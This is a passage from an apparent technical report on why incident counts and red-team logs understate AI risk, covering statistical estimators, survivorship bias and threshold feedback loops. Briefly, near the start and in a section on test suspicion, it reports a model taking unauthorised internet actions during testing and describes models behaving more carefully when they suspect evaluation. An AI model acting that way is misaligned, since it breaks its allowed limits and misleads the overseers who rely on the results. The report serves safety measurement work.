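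Detection efforts have since increased. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reviews nearly all of its internal use of agents. METR (2026) also scanned its own tests and reported in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A count of zero after such a scan is better evidence than a zero from before anyone had searched, so a chart shouldn't show the two as equal points. Even the count of four depends on whose tests are included. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute from its own testing, in which Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet.

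### What a count of zero can rule out

Even with perfect recording, an absence of incidents doesn't prove an absence of risk. Let p be the chance that a request leads to a recorded incident, and suppose that p is the same for every request and that requests are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no incidents in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

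(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When no incidents occur in n trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true incident rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no incidents would be less than 5%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this rule of three in 1983.

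The rule of three is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of heart-monitored beds and moves low-risk patients to ordinary ones. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has come to harm. By the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%. The hospital has in effect loosened a safety control, and 100 uneventful cases are weak evidence that the change was safe.

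Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For example, Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, so it missed none in four trials, and the upper limit on its miss rate is 53%. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't quite rule out a miss rate that high. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

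### From recorded incidents back to the hazard

The recorded incident rate is only the starting point for assessing a safety threshold. Suppose a filter with 99% recall has handled one million requests without a recorded incident, and staff record 20% of the harmful events that occur.

| Quantity | Calculation | Upper limit per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful events that occur with the filter | 3 ÷ 0.20 | 15 |
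| Harmful events that would occur without it | 15 ÷ 0.01 | 1,500 |

A manager who sees zero incidents therefore can't rule out that removing the filter would lead to 1,500 harmful events per million requests. There might also be none, since 1,500 is only an upper limit. Loosening the filter until its recall was 95% would raise the upper limit on harmful events that occur from 15 to 75 per million.

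The last row of the table depends heavily on the recall figure. The limit without the filter would be 150 at 90% recall and 15,000 at 99.9%. An operator who knows only that recall is between 90% and 99.9% can only narrow this limit to a hundredfold range, even if the 20% is exact.

The calculation also assumes that staff are equally likely to record every harmful event and, like the earlier projections, that N and h would stay the same if the filter were removed. Its assumption that requests are independent is doubtful, because hundreds of people may use the same jailbreak in the week it spreads online. In the extreme case, harm in a given month depends entirely on whether a jailbreak is circulating, so a year without incidents counts as 12 trials, however many requests the service handled. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 22% on the monthly chance of harm.

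An upper limit can also mislead a manager who treats it as the likely value. A new service with 1,000 requests and no incidents has an upper limit of 3,000 incidents per million requests, while an old one might have a well-measured rate of 100 per million. Ranking services by their upper limits would direct attention to the new service only because there is less data on it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that being conservative in this way can backfire in later decisions.

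The paper recommends Bayesian statistics instead, in which an analyst states how plausible different rates seemed beforehand (the prior) and updates that judgement with the data. When there have been no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. This is true even of standard priors meant to express ignorance. After a million requests without an incident, one such prior gives an average estimate of one incident per million, and another gives half that. The paper therefore favours basing the prior on real information about the system and using the full range of plausible rates that results, instead of a single cautious number.

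### Why quiet operation can't prove extreme safety

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how anyone could demonstrate that critical software almost never fails. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that the discussions began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand identical machines running in parallel.

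AI services have an advantage here, because a popular one can handle three billion requests fairly quickly. That volume helps in estimating the rate of harms that any request might cause. For an attack that only a highly skilled person could carry out, though, the relevant number of trials is the number of such people who have tried, which may be a handful.

The Bayesian version of the argument shows how prior evidence enters. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, and a system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

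t / (t + s)

After one quiet year, then, the chance of a second is only one half, and the chance of ten more in a row is 1 in 11. This prior is pessimistic, since it gives high failure rates as much weight as low ones. An engineer may have better information, such as the record of earlier versions or a mathematical proof about part of the code. If that information is worth b hours of quiet operation, the chance becomes

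(b + t) / (b + t + s)

Suppose a regulator wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, and the developer has tested it for 1,000 hours. The prior evidence must then be equivalent to 999,999,000 hours of testing. The test supplies only one millionth of the total, so the regulator has to be almost convinced before it begins. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining several kinds of evidence, but not enough to reach such extreme targets.

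The same reasoning limits how much a quiet year can inform a decision about a filter. Prior evidence about the filter might come from tests, the system's design, or experience with similar filters. Attackers change their methods, so a year of past operation may provide less than a year's worth of evidence about the future. The quiet hours were also recorded at the old threshold, so they don't directly show what would happen at a looser one.

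### Rare events that outweigh all the others

Counts become even less useful when a few events cause most of the damage. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, by Srivastava and Sah (2026), expresses expected loss as the product of the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of the harm. An incident count reflects the first two factors together but not severity. Srivastava and Sah's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. An incident count would include that event once, the same as a fault that cost $1,000.

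Losses of this kind often have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In an invented example, losses range from $1,000 to $1 billion, and a loss of at least ten times a given size is about a tenth as common. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 then add as much to the expected total as losses between $100 million and $1 billion, and half of the total comes from events above $1 million. Only about one incident in a thousand is that large, so a record of 1,000 incidents would contain one on average and none about 37% of the time. An estimate based on a record with none would miss half of the expected loss, even though it drew on 1,000 incidents.

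Even a long record may not reveal a dangerous change of threshold. A filter might leave a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If loosening it raises the chance to 3%, the expected loss rises to $300 million a year. The operator would still have a 74% chance of avoiding a disaster for the next ten years, compared with 90% at the old setting. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence about which risk the operator had been running.

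Past AI losses may also be a poor guide to the size of future ones. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe as systems grow more capable. More than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models, so a single defect could harm many customers at once. Trout and colleagues expect insurers' usual models, which are based on past losses, to lag behind the technology.

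### Where counts are informative

Incident counts are most reliable for harms that are frequent, quickly visible and moderate in size. A bot that gives customers the wrong refund amount will cause complaints within days, and no single error will outweigh all the others. Some more serious harms are also well recorded because the law or an institution requires it. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings and drug-safety registries in their highest tier of evidence, which an analyst can read directly without estimating from partial sources.

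Changes in risk are much easier to detect when incidents are frequent. If staff normally record 400 incidents a month, chance alone will usually move the count by about 20 in either direction, so a 10% increase would stand out after a month or two, and a doubling within days. A service that averages 1.5 recorded incidents a year will have three or more in about one year out of five, even if its risk stays the same. If its risk doubles, it will still have at most one incident in about one year out of five.

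Incomplete data can still support a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues use public databases as a lower bound, since the true amount of harm can't be less than what has been documented. Trends are also more reliable than totals when the collection method stays fixed. If a database catches 5% of cases in both years and its count doubles, the number of actual cases has probably doubled as well. The operator can infer this without knowing the 5% figure, as long as they know it hasn't changed.

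## Which failures red-team logs leave out

A red-team log may contain thousands of attacks when the incident record contains only one or two events. But an attack is logged only if it passes several filters, and the failures that are filtered out may matter most. Judging a whole group by the cases that passed an earlier filter is called survivorship bias. The best-known example comes from the Second World War.

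### The planes that came back

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) reprints eight memoranda that the mathematician Abraham Wald wrote in 1943 for a research group at Columbia University. Wald wanted to know how easily enemy fire could bring down an aircraft, but nobody could inspect the aircraft that had gone down. In one of his hypothetical examples, 400 planes attack a target and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four.

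Wald assumed that enemy fire caused every loss and, in this example, that a plane's earlier hits did not weaken it. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a hit. A plane that takes two hits returns with probability q², so the 29 that came back with two hits stand for 29/q² planes on course to take two. All the planes that escaped fire returned, which leaves 160 that were hit:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

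The solution is about 0.85, so a hit brings a plane down roughly 15% of the time. Wald then compared where returning planes had holes with where bullets would have landed if they had struck each part in proportion to its area.

| Part | Share of the plane's area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit brings the plane down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
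| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The returning planes had 202 hits in all. If hits were spread evenly by area, about 54 would have been on the engines, but only 39 were. To estimate the chance of surviving an engine hit, Wald multiplied 0.85, the overall chance of surviving a hit, by the engines' share of the observed hits (19.3%) divided by their share of the area (26.9%), which gives 0.61.

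Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the popular scene in which the air force plans to add armour where returning planes have the most holes and Wald tells the officers to protect the engines instead. Wald's memoranda are highly technical, and he came closest to giving advice when he remarked that such results could guide the placing of armour. Some of the story is probably true, because his colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, found that the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots was drawn around 2005 by Cameron Moll, who showed it in talks at web conferences.

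Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew, from outside the damage record, how many planes had set out and where the hits would fall if every plane came home. To correct a red-team log in the same way, an analyst needs to know how many attacks the testers tried and what range of attacks real adversaries would try. Many logs don't record the number of attempts, and nobody knows the range of real attacks with much confidence.

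### Six filters on a red-team log

| Stage | What the log loses | How the system looks as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting testers | Attacks that need skills or resources the testers lack | Safer |
| Upstream filters | Weaknesses of the model behind them | Safer by count, worse by rate |
| Stopping | Failures that take longer to find, or that lie beyond a first success | Safer by count, sometimes worse by rate |
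| Saving | Attempts that failed | Worse |
| Patching | Failures that somebody has marked as fixed | Safer |
| Carrying tests over | Attacks that failed against the previous model | Safer |

Testers are people a developer could find, hire and trust. Even a group as large and varied as GPT-4o's testers lacks some advantages of a criminal group with a year to work. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), which covers automated security tests, therefore limits its estimate of the remaining risk to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the tester. An analyst can also overestimate harm by applying expert testers' success rate to all harmful requests in ordinary traffic, because experts succeed more often than casual misusers.

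Upstream filters stop some attacks before they reach the model, so a log kept at the model leaves them out. Suppose testers make 100 attempts and a classifier blocks 80, of which the model would have refused 70 and answered 10. The model receives the other 20 and answers 8. The log shows 8 failures in 20 attempts, or 40%. Without the classifier, there would have been 18 failures in 100 attempts, or 18%. The log therefore overstates how often the model would fail across all the attempts. It also omits the 10 failures that the classifier prevented, which a developer needs to know about before loosening or removing the classifier.

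Testers often stop because the money has run out or an approach seems hopeless. Ten testers who work eight hours each will never find a failure that takes one person thirty hours of continuous work, even though they work eighty hours in total. Testers may also stop after their first success, which leaves other failures undiscovered and can make the measured success rate too high. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success and each tester stops at the first one, the average of their individual success rates is about 26%, because a tester who succeeds immediately has a rate of 100%. Dividing total successes by total attempts across many testers gives a figure close to the true 10%.

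If testers save only their successful attacks, readers can't calculate how often a safeguard fails. A safeguard that failed five times in 50 attempts would have the same log as one that failed five times in 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues could report that they found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Had they kept only the vulnerability, a reader couldn't have told how many attempts they had made.

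Engineers usually remove a failure from the list of open problems once they have patched it. If testers find ten new failures every month and engineers patch all ten, the list is empty at the end of each month, even though testers are finding failures as fast as ever. Some patches cover only the version of the attack that a tester reported, and deleting the entry removes the easiest way to check whether the failure has come back.

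Finally, when testers choose which attacks to run on the next model, the natural choice is those that worked on the last one. The tests then omit any attack that failed on the old model but would work on the new one.

### Why success rates fall on old attacks

Because a language model's answers vary, the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a team tries 1,000 attacks that each have a 10% chance of working, and saves the 100 or so that succeed as a test set. If the team reruns the set, about 10 will succeed, so the success rate falls from 100% to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. The drop would be smaller in practice because some attacks are more reliable than others, but selecting attacks that have already succeeded always produces some drop if luck played a part.

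Developers also train their fixes on the attacks they have found. A lower success rate on those attacks may mean that the model has become harder to misuse, or that the fixes work only on those examples. Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* calls this problem in software testing the "pesticide paradox": every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find, as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it can't kill. When a program passes a test suite every time, that may show only that engineers have fixed the bugs the suite covers.

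Researchers who build test sets for language models met the same problem when they began to collect examples that existing models got wrong. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects comparisons between models. They took four standard test sets and used a model, the "adversary", to remove the easy questions. They used simple classifiers to answer each question from the adversary's internal representation of it, and discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They did this with 18 models as adversaries and tested all 18 on the questions that remained each time.

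On one test set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The scores were then so close that a few questions could change the models' ranking. Nearly every model also fell several places when it was itself the adversary, and none rose. Human annotators had disagreed more often on the remaining questions, so some may have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

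Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in a test set that people had written to fool a model, which is closer to red-teaming. In its later rounds, most models did no better than chance, and the targeted model did markedly worse. A new model can therefore beat its predecessor on the predecessor's failures without being better in general. Red-team logs may have the labelling problem too, since borderline answers that one reviewer calls harmful and another doesn't are likely to be overrepresented among the attacks logged as successes.

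In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Such a collection can leave out skills that those models have already mastered, so a later model could lack those skills without anyone noticing. A model can also score well by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the set doesn't include the questions that would expose the new ones. Bowman and Dahl still saw a use for adversarial testing, and suggested combining frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark with periodic contests that compare how hard it is to find failures in each of several systems.

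They also pointed out that more accurate systems need larger tests. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%, although both changes remove a twentieth of the errors. A set of old attacks big enough to compare two weak safeguards may therefore be far too small to compare two strong ones.

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but the problem comes from how the researchers chose the questions, so it affects larger models too. A developer can reduce it by keeping a random half of the successful attacks out of training. If the new model resists 98% of the attacks it trained on and only 60% of the rest, much of the apparent progress is specific to the training examples. Running the old model again on both halves shows how much of the remaining drop in attack success is due to chance.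 The most direct comparison is to give equally skilled testers the same amount of time to make new attacks on each model.

Old attacks are still useful as a warning. If their success rate rises, a fix has probably stopped working, and the selection effects described here can't easily explain the increase.

### Estimating what the testers did not find

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a search has missed from the pattern of what it found. One is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed during the war while breaking the German Enigma codes. Sort the failures into types, and let f₁ be the number of types that appeared exactly once in n sessions. The chance that the next session shows a type nobody has seen before is approximately

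f₁/n

If testers run 1,000 sessions and 25 failure types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next session produces a new failure type is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. Sessions without any failure count as one very common type. For 25 of the sessions, the failure type appears in none of the other 999. Each of those failures would have been new if its session had come last, so the next session should produce a new type about as often.

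*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by generating large numbers of inputs to try to trigger errors. If fuzzing has found no errors, the tester counts types of program behaviour instead of types of error. An input that triggers a new error also shows a new behaviour, so the chance of a new error is at most the chance of a new behaviour. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches the method as a way to estimate the remaining risk after a search that found no vulnerabilities. The method complements the earlier rule for a count of zero because it uses the behaviours observed during testing.

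The estimate measures the probability of encountering a missing type, not how many types are missing or how severe they are. A 2.5% chance might come from 25 unseen types that each occur in one session in 1,000, or from 2,500 that each occur in one session in 100,000. The estimate can also be imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's expected squared error at between 0.608/n and 0.617/n in the worst case. For 1,000 sessions, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, as large as the estimate, though the error is usually smaller when one-off types are as uncommon as they are here.

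The estimated chance that the next failure will be new depends on what counts as a type of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short pieces of text, such as scoring criteria, by how many words they shared. When the groups were narrow, nearly every item formed its own type, and the estimated chance that the next would be new stayed close to 100%. A red team that treats each wording of an attack as a new type will get a similar result, while a team that puts every failure under "jailbreak" will soon conclude that nothing is left to find. Red teams therefore have to define their types before they start counting.

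Types that occur together cause another error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example of a program with a long branch that the fuzzer first enters on its hundredth run. That run raises the number of code sections seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such section, which is three of the 100, for an estimate of 3%. Two statisticians first devised this correction for characters in Chinese poetry. On eight real programs, the corrected estimator's median error was a fifth of the original's.

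Red-team sessions can have the same structure, since one successful bypass may allow many kinds of harmful answer. If 21 of the 25 one-off types came from a single session and the other four from separate ones, only five sessions contained a one-off type. The corrected estimate would be 0.5%, and the original 2.5% would make the system look worse than it is.

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many types exist in total. Suppose two teams attack the same system without contact. Team A finds 40 failure types, Team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of Team A's 40 types, or 30%, so it probably found about 30% of all the types there are. The estimated total is

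40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two teams found 58 different failure types between them, which leaves about 42 of an estimated 100 unfound. This estimate is uncertain because the overlap between the teams' findings is small. The overlap could easily have been 10 or 14 by chance, which would have changed the estimated total to 120 or 86.

This method fails when some failures are much easier to find than others, even if the teams are independent. Suppose a system has 50 easy failure types, of which each team finds 80%, and 500 hard ones, of which each finds 2%. Each team should find about 50 types, and about 32 should be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. Because both teams found the same easy failures, the formula gives a total of about 78 instead of 550, and the system looks far safer than it is.

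### When testers learn from one another

Both estimators rely on the searches being independent. But testers share what works, as a good red team should. Suppose Team A and Team B in the first example exchange tips, and their lists now have 24 types in common instead of 12. The estimated total falls from 100 to 50. The teams have found 46 different types, so only four seem to remain, but the true number is 54.

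Sharing lowers the Good–Turing estimate too. If colleagues repeat 20 of the 25 one-off finds, that leaves five failure types seen only once in 1,020 sessions. The estimate drops from 2.5% to 0.5%, even though nobody has explored anything new. The testers are also getting better at finding failures, so the real chance of a new discovery may have gone up.

Fuzzing has an automated version of the same problem. Some fuzzers generate every input from a fixed collection of examples, but a greybox fuzzer adds each input that reaches new code to its collection and builds later inputs from it. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that a greybox fuzzer's chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the search. The standard estimators assume that this chance stays the same, which causes an error called adaptive bias.

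Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer learns as it searches. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below an agreed limit might need to search orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls that low. A red team that uses the same stopping rule could make the same mistake, although its members learn less mechanically than a fuzzer does, and the size of the error may be quite different.

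Later work hasn't produced a dependable correction. When Lee and Böhme tested estimators designed for greybox fuzzing, one was at least a hundred times too low on every program. Two others were too high on average, and even the better one was off by a factor of more than 30. Some researchers believe that adaptive bias becomes small once the number of types seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) proposed to test waiting for that point as a remedy. They planned to compare ordinary greybox fuzzers with versions that don't learn, and to use artificial programs in which they know how much there is to find.

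Red teams can avoid some of the problem through scheduling. Two teams could work separately for the first week, hand in their lists of failures, and only then share methods. The first week's lists would support a capture–recapture estimate, and the later collaboration would find more failures. The estimate would cover only failures the teams could have found in that week, before they learned from each other.

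### Models that suspect a test

Some language models write that they suspect they are being tested. That alone doesn't prove that they changed their behaviour, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the log will make it look safer than it is in use. The bias can also go the other way, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic found in its test transcripts, the model had written that its surroundings were simulated.

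More testing of the same kind won't reveal failures that occur only in ordinary use if the model behaves unusually well in every test session. These failures won't appear on either red team's list or add to the count of failure types seen only once. Estimates based on the overlap between the lists, or on that count, can therefore indicate that the search is nearly complete. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare sessions in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

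### What a log has to record

Most of these problems are easier to correct if testers record some basic facts at the time.

| Field | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failures | Calculate a success rate and count the types seen only once |
| Hours and computing power spent, for each tester | Distinguish a strong safeguard from one that few people tried hard to break |
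| Reason for stopping | Separate success from boredom, lack of money or the end of a contract |
| Version and threshold of each safeguard, and which ones were switched on | Compare results from the same system and find out what an upstream filter stopped |
| Tester's skill and relevant experience | Judge which real attackers the results apply to |
| Failure type, under a definition fixed in advance | Use Good–Turing or capture–recapture |
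| Other testers' results that the tester had seen | Check whether two searches were independent |
| Whether developers later trained on the attack | Keep old examples from passing as new evidence |

Suppose 20 testers attack a safeguard. Five break it after eight hours each, and 15 give up after 16 hours each. If the log records only the successes, the safeguard appears to last about eight hours. The full log contains 280 hours of work and five successes, or one success per 56 hours. This calculation treats abandoned attempts as censored, like a lamp test that ends while the lamp is still burning.

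The 56-hour figure depends on the assumption that every tester still trying has the same chance of success in the next hour. Testers who give up because they are making no progress probably have a lower chance than those who carry on, so the true average is likely to be longer. The assumption is more reasonable if testers stopped because their contracts ended. The analyst can tell the two cases apart only if someone wrote down the reason.

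## How repeated updates move a threshold

Suppose a control cuts 1,000 harmful events a year to 10, so its recall is 99%. A reviewer sees 10 events in the record, mistakes that number for the underlying hazard, and decides that one event a year would be acceptable. The reviewer concludes that 90% recall is enough, since stopping nine events out of ten leaves one. The operator loosens the control to 90%, but the real hazard is still 1,000 events a year, so 100 get through the next year.

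If the reviewer repeats the exercise, 100 becomes the new estimate of the hazard. Reducing 100 events to one takes 99% recall, so the operator tightens the control and the count falls to 10 again. In general, a reviewer who estimates the hazard at E events lets through 1/E of the harmful events, so 1,000/E occur. The table compares this reviewer with a more cautious one, who averages each year's count with the previous estimate. Both start from an estimate of 10, and staff record every event.

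| Year | Estimate from the last count alone | Events that year | Estimate averaged with the old one | Events that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 55 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 37 | 27 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 32 | 32 |

The first reviewer alternates between 10 and 100 events indefinitely. The cautious reviewer settles at about 32 events, where the estimated hazard matches the count every year. This match seems to confirm the estimate, but the real hazard is about 30 times larger. The only sign of the error is that the reviewer expects one event each year and gets 32.

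### When a score predicts its own effect

Medical researchers encountered this problem with the risk scores doctors use to decide whom to treat. Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that a prognostic model's success could make its predictions look wrong, because doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when analysts repeatedly refit such a score and replace the old version.

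Let X be a patient's characteristics and let Y = 1 be a bad outcome, such as an emergency admission to hospital. The first score, ρ₀(X), estimates the chance of a bad outcome when nobody has a score to act on. A second score, fitted after doctors have started to use the first, estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

The "do" term means that somebody computed the old score and gave it to people who could act on it. Suppose the old score shows that a drug raises the risk of admission, and doctors take patients off it. To an analyst who then compares patients' original prescriptions with their later outcomes, the drug will look much safer than it is. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors lose the warning. Liley and colleagues compare this to judging the need for flu vaccination by the amount of flu in a vaccinated population.

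Each score now depends on the one before it:

ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁)

The function h gives the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the previous score. It slopes downward because a higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the risk. Exactly one score therefore equals the risk that remains after doctors act on it. Liley and colleagues prove that if, at that score, h falls by at least one unit for every unit the score rises, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they started there. They also prove that the scores converge if treatment responds only weakly to the score and risk only weakly to treatment. The final score then correctly predicts the risk that remains after people have acted on it.

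The two reviewers in the table show both patterns. For the first, h(E) = 1,000/E, which has a slope of exactly −1 at the balance point of 31.6. Averaging makes the slope there zero, so the cautious reviewer gets close to the balance point within four years.

Neither pattern drifts endlessly, because loosening the threshold raises the next incident count, which leads the reviewer to tighten it. A threshold can keep loosening only if something weakens that response, such as poor recording or harm so rare that some years have no incidents even at a looser setting. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the score fits the latest data perfectly, each round involves new people, and the underlying risk stays the same. Attackers who learn from earlier rounds would violate the last assumption.

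Liley and colleagues show with an example that scores can converge and still reduce harm less than the same treatment budget allows. They also show that a better statistical method can appear to perform worse after deployment, so an organisation might reject an improvement. An analyst who finds that an old score now predicts too much harm has to work out whether the world has become safer, as naive updating assumes, or the score has been preventing harm.

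An alternative is to keep using the old score and add the new one on top. A developer could similarly leave a filter in place and train a second filter on what gets past it. The second score then estimates the risk that remains with the first in use, and people use it under the conditions in which the analyst fitted it. In a simplified case, Liley and colleagues found conditions under which this brings everyone towards the same level of risk. Under other plausible assumptions, the scores moved chaotically, and the cost of adding interventions can grow without limit.

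Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave a more general condition for convergence in a theory called performative prediction, which studies models that change the population they predict. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate it as

εβ/γ < 1

ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, and β measures how strongly the slope of the training loss reacts to a change in the data. The loss is the error that training minimises, and γ measures how sharply it curves around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the best model moves when the data change. If the ratio εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, so ten rounds reduce it to a thousandth or less. The condition also requires outcomes for the whole population, which a filter that blocks requests doesn't provide.

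### How one retraining can cause false alarms

Naive updating can make a model worse well before its scores stabilize. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 admissions to intensive care. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly clears. If specificity starts at 80% and falls by a quarter, to 60%, the share of these patients who trigger false alarms doubles from 20% to 40%.

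Models also interfered with one another. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when its training data came from a period when doctors were using a separate kidney injury model. When hospitals in the simulation introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. An AI service with several filters could have the same problem, because one filter removes cases from the data that engineers use to tune the next.

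Retraining can make a system more permissive, as in the flu example, but it can also lower specificity, which means more alarms. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, which covers the same study, includes a warning that indiscriminate use and updating of such models will cause "false alarms, unnecessary testing, and increased costs". The direction of the error depends on what a control has changed in the data and on how the analyst sets the new cut-off.

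### Why accuracy may not reveal the damage

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking whether a model still predicts well can fail to catch a bad update, even after one deployment. In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

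Some invented numbers show why the model's accuracy rises. Half of the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
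| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. The new policy raises the AUC by widening the gap between the two groups. It also causes one patient in ten to die within six months instead of living longer, but a dashboard that tracks the AUC shows an improvement.

Safety filters usually have the reverse problem, where a beneficial control makes its own score look worse. Suppose that without a filter, 10% of high-scoring requests and 1% of low-scoring ones would lead to harm. If a filter blocks all the high-scoring requests, the records will show harm from 1% of the low-scoring requests and none of the high-scoring ones. An analyst who treats blocked requests as harmless would then conclude that a high score indicates safety. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that operators may withdraw a useful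 model for this reason.

They also examined calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A filter's score should therefore overestimate the harm that remains once the filter is working. These results come from a simple setup with two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, so they don't give a general rule for interpreting a change in AUC.

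A related example comes from AI training, where developers relied on a test set instead of incidents. *C-Instrument* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, to adjust when a model refuses. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, fell from 22.4% to 12.8%. The share of harmful requests that the model answered barely changed on the developers' own scoreboard, but it rose on every independent set of prompts, most of all on prompts written to get around safeguards. Without the independent sets, the developers would have seen only the benefit of the looser boundary.

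### A rule that moves in steps

An operator can also adjust a threshold without estimating the hazard. Suppose the operator loosens it by a steps after every quarter without a recorded incident and tightens it by b steps after every quarter with one. If incidents occur in a share p of quarters, the average movement per quarter towards a looser setting is

a(1 − p) − bp

The movements balance when this equals zero, which gives

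p = a/(a + b)

| Loosening step (a) | Tightening step (b) | Quarters with an incident at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
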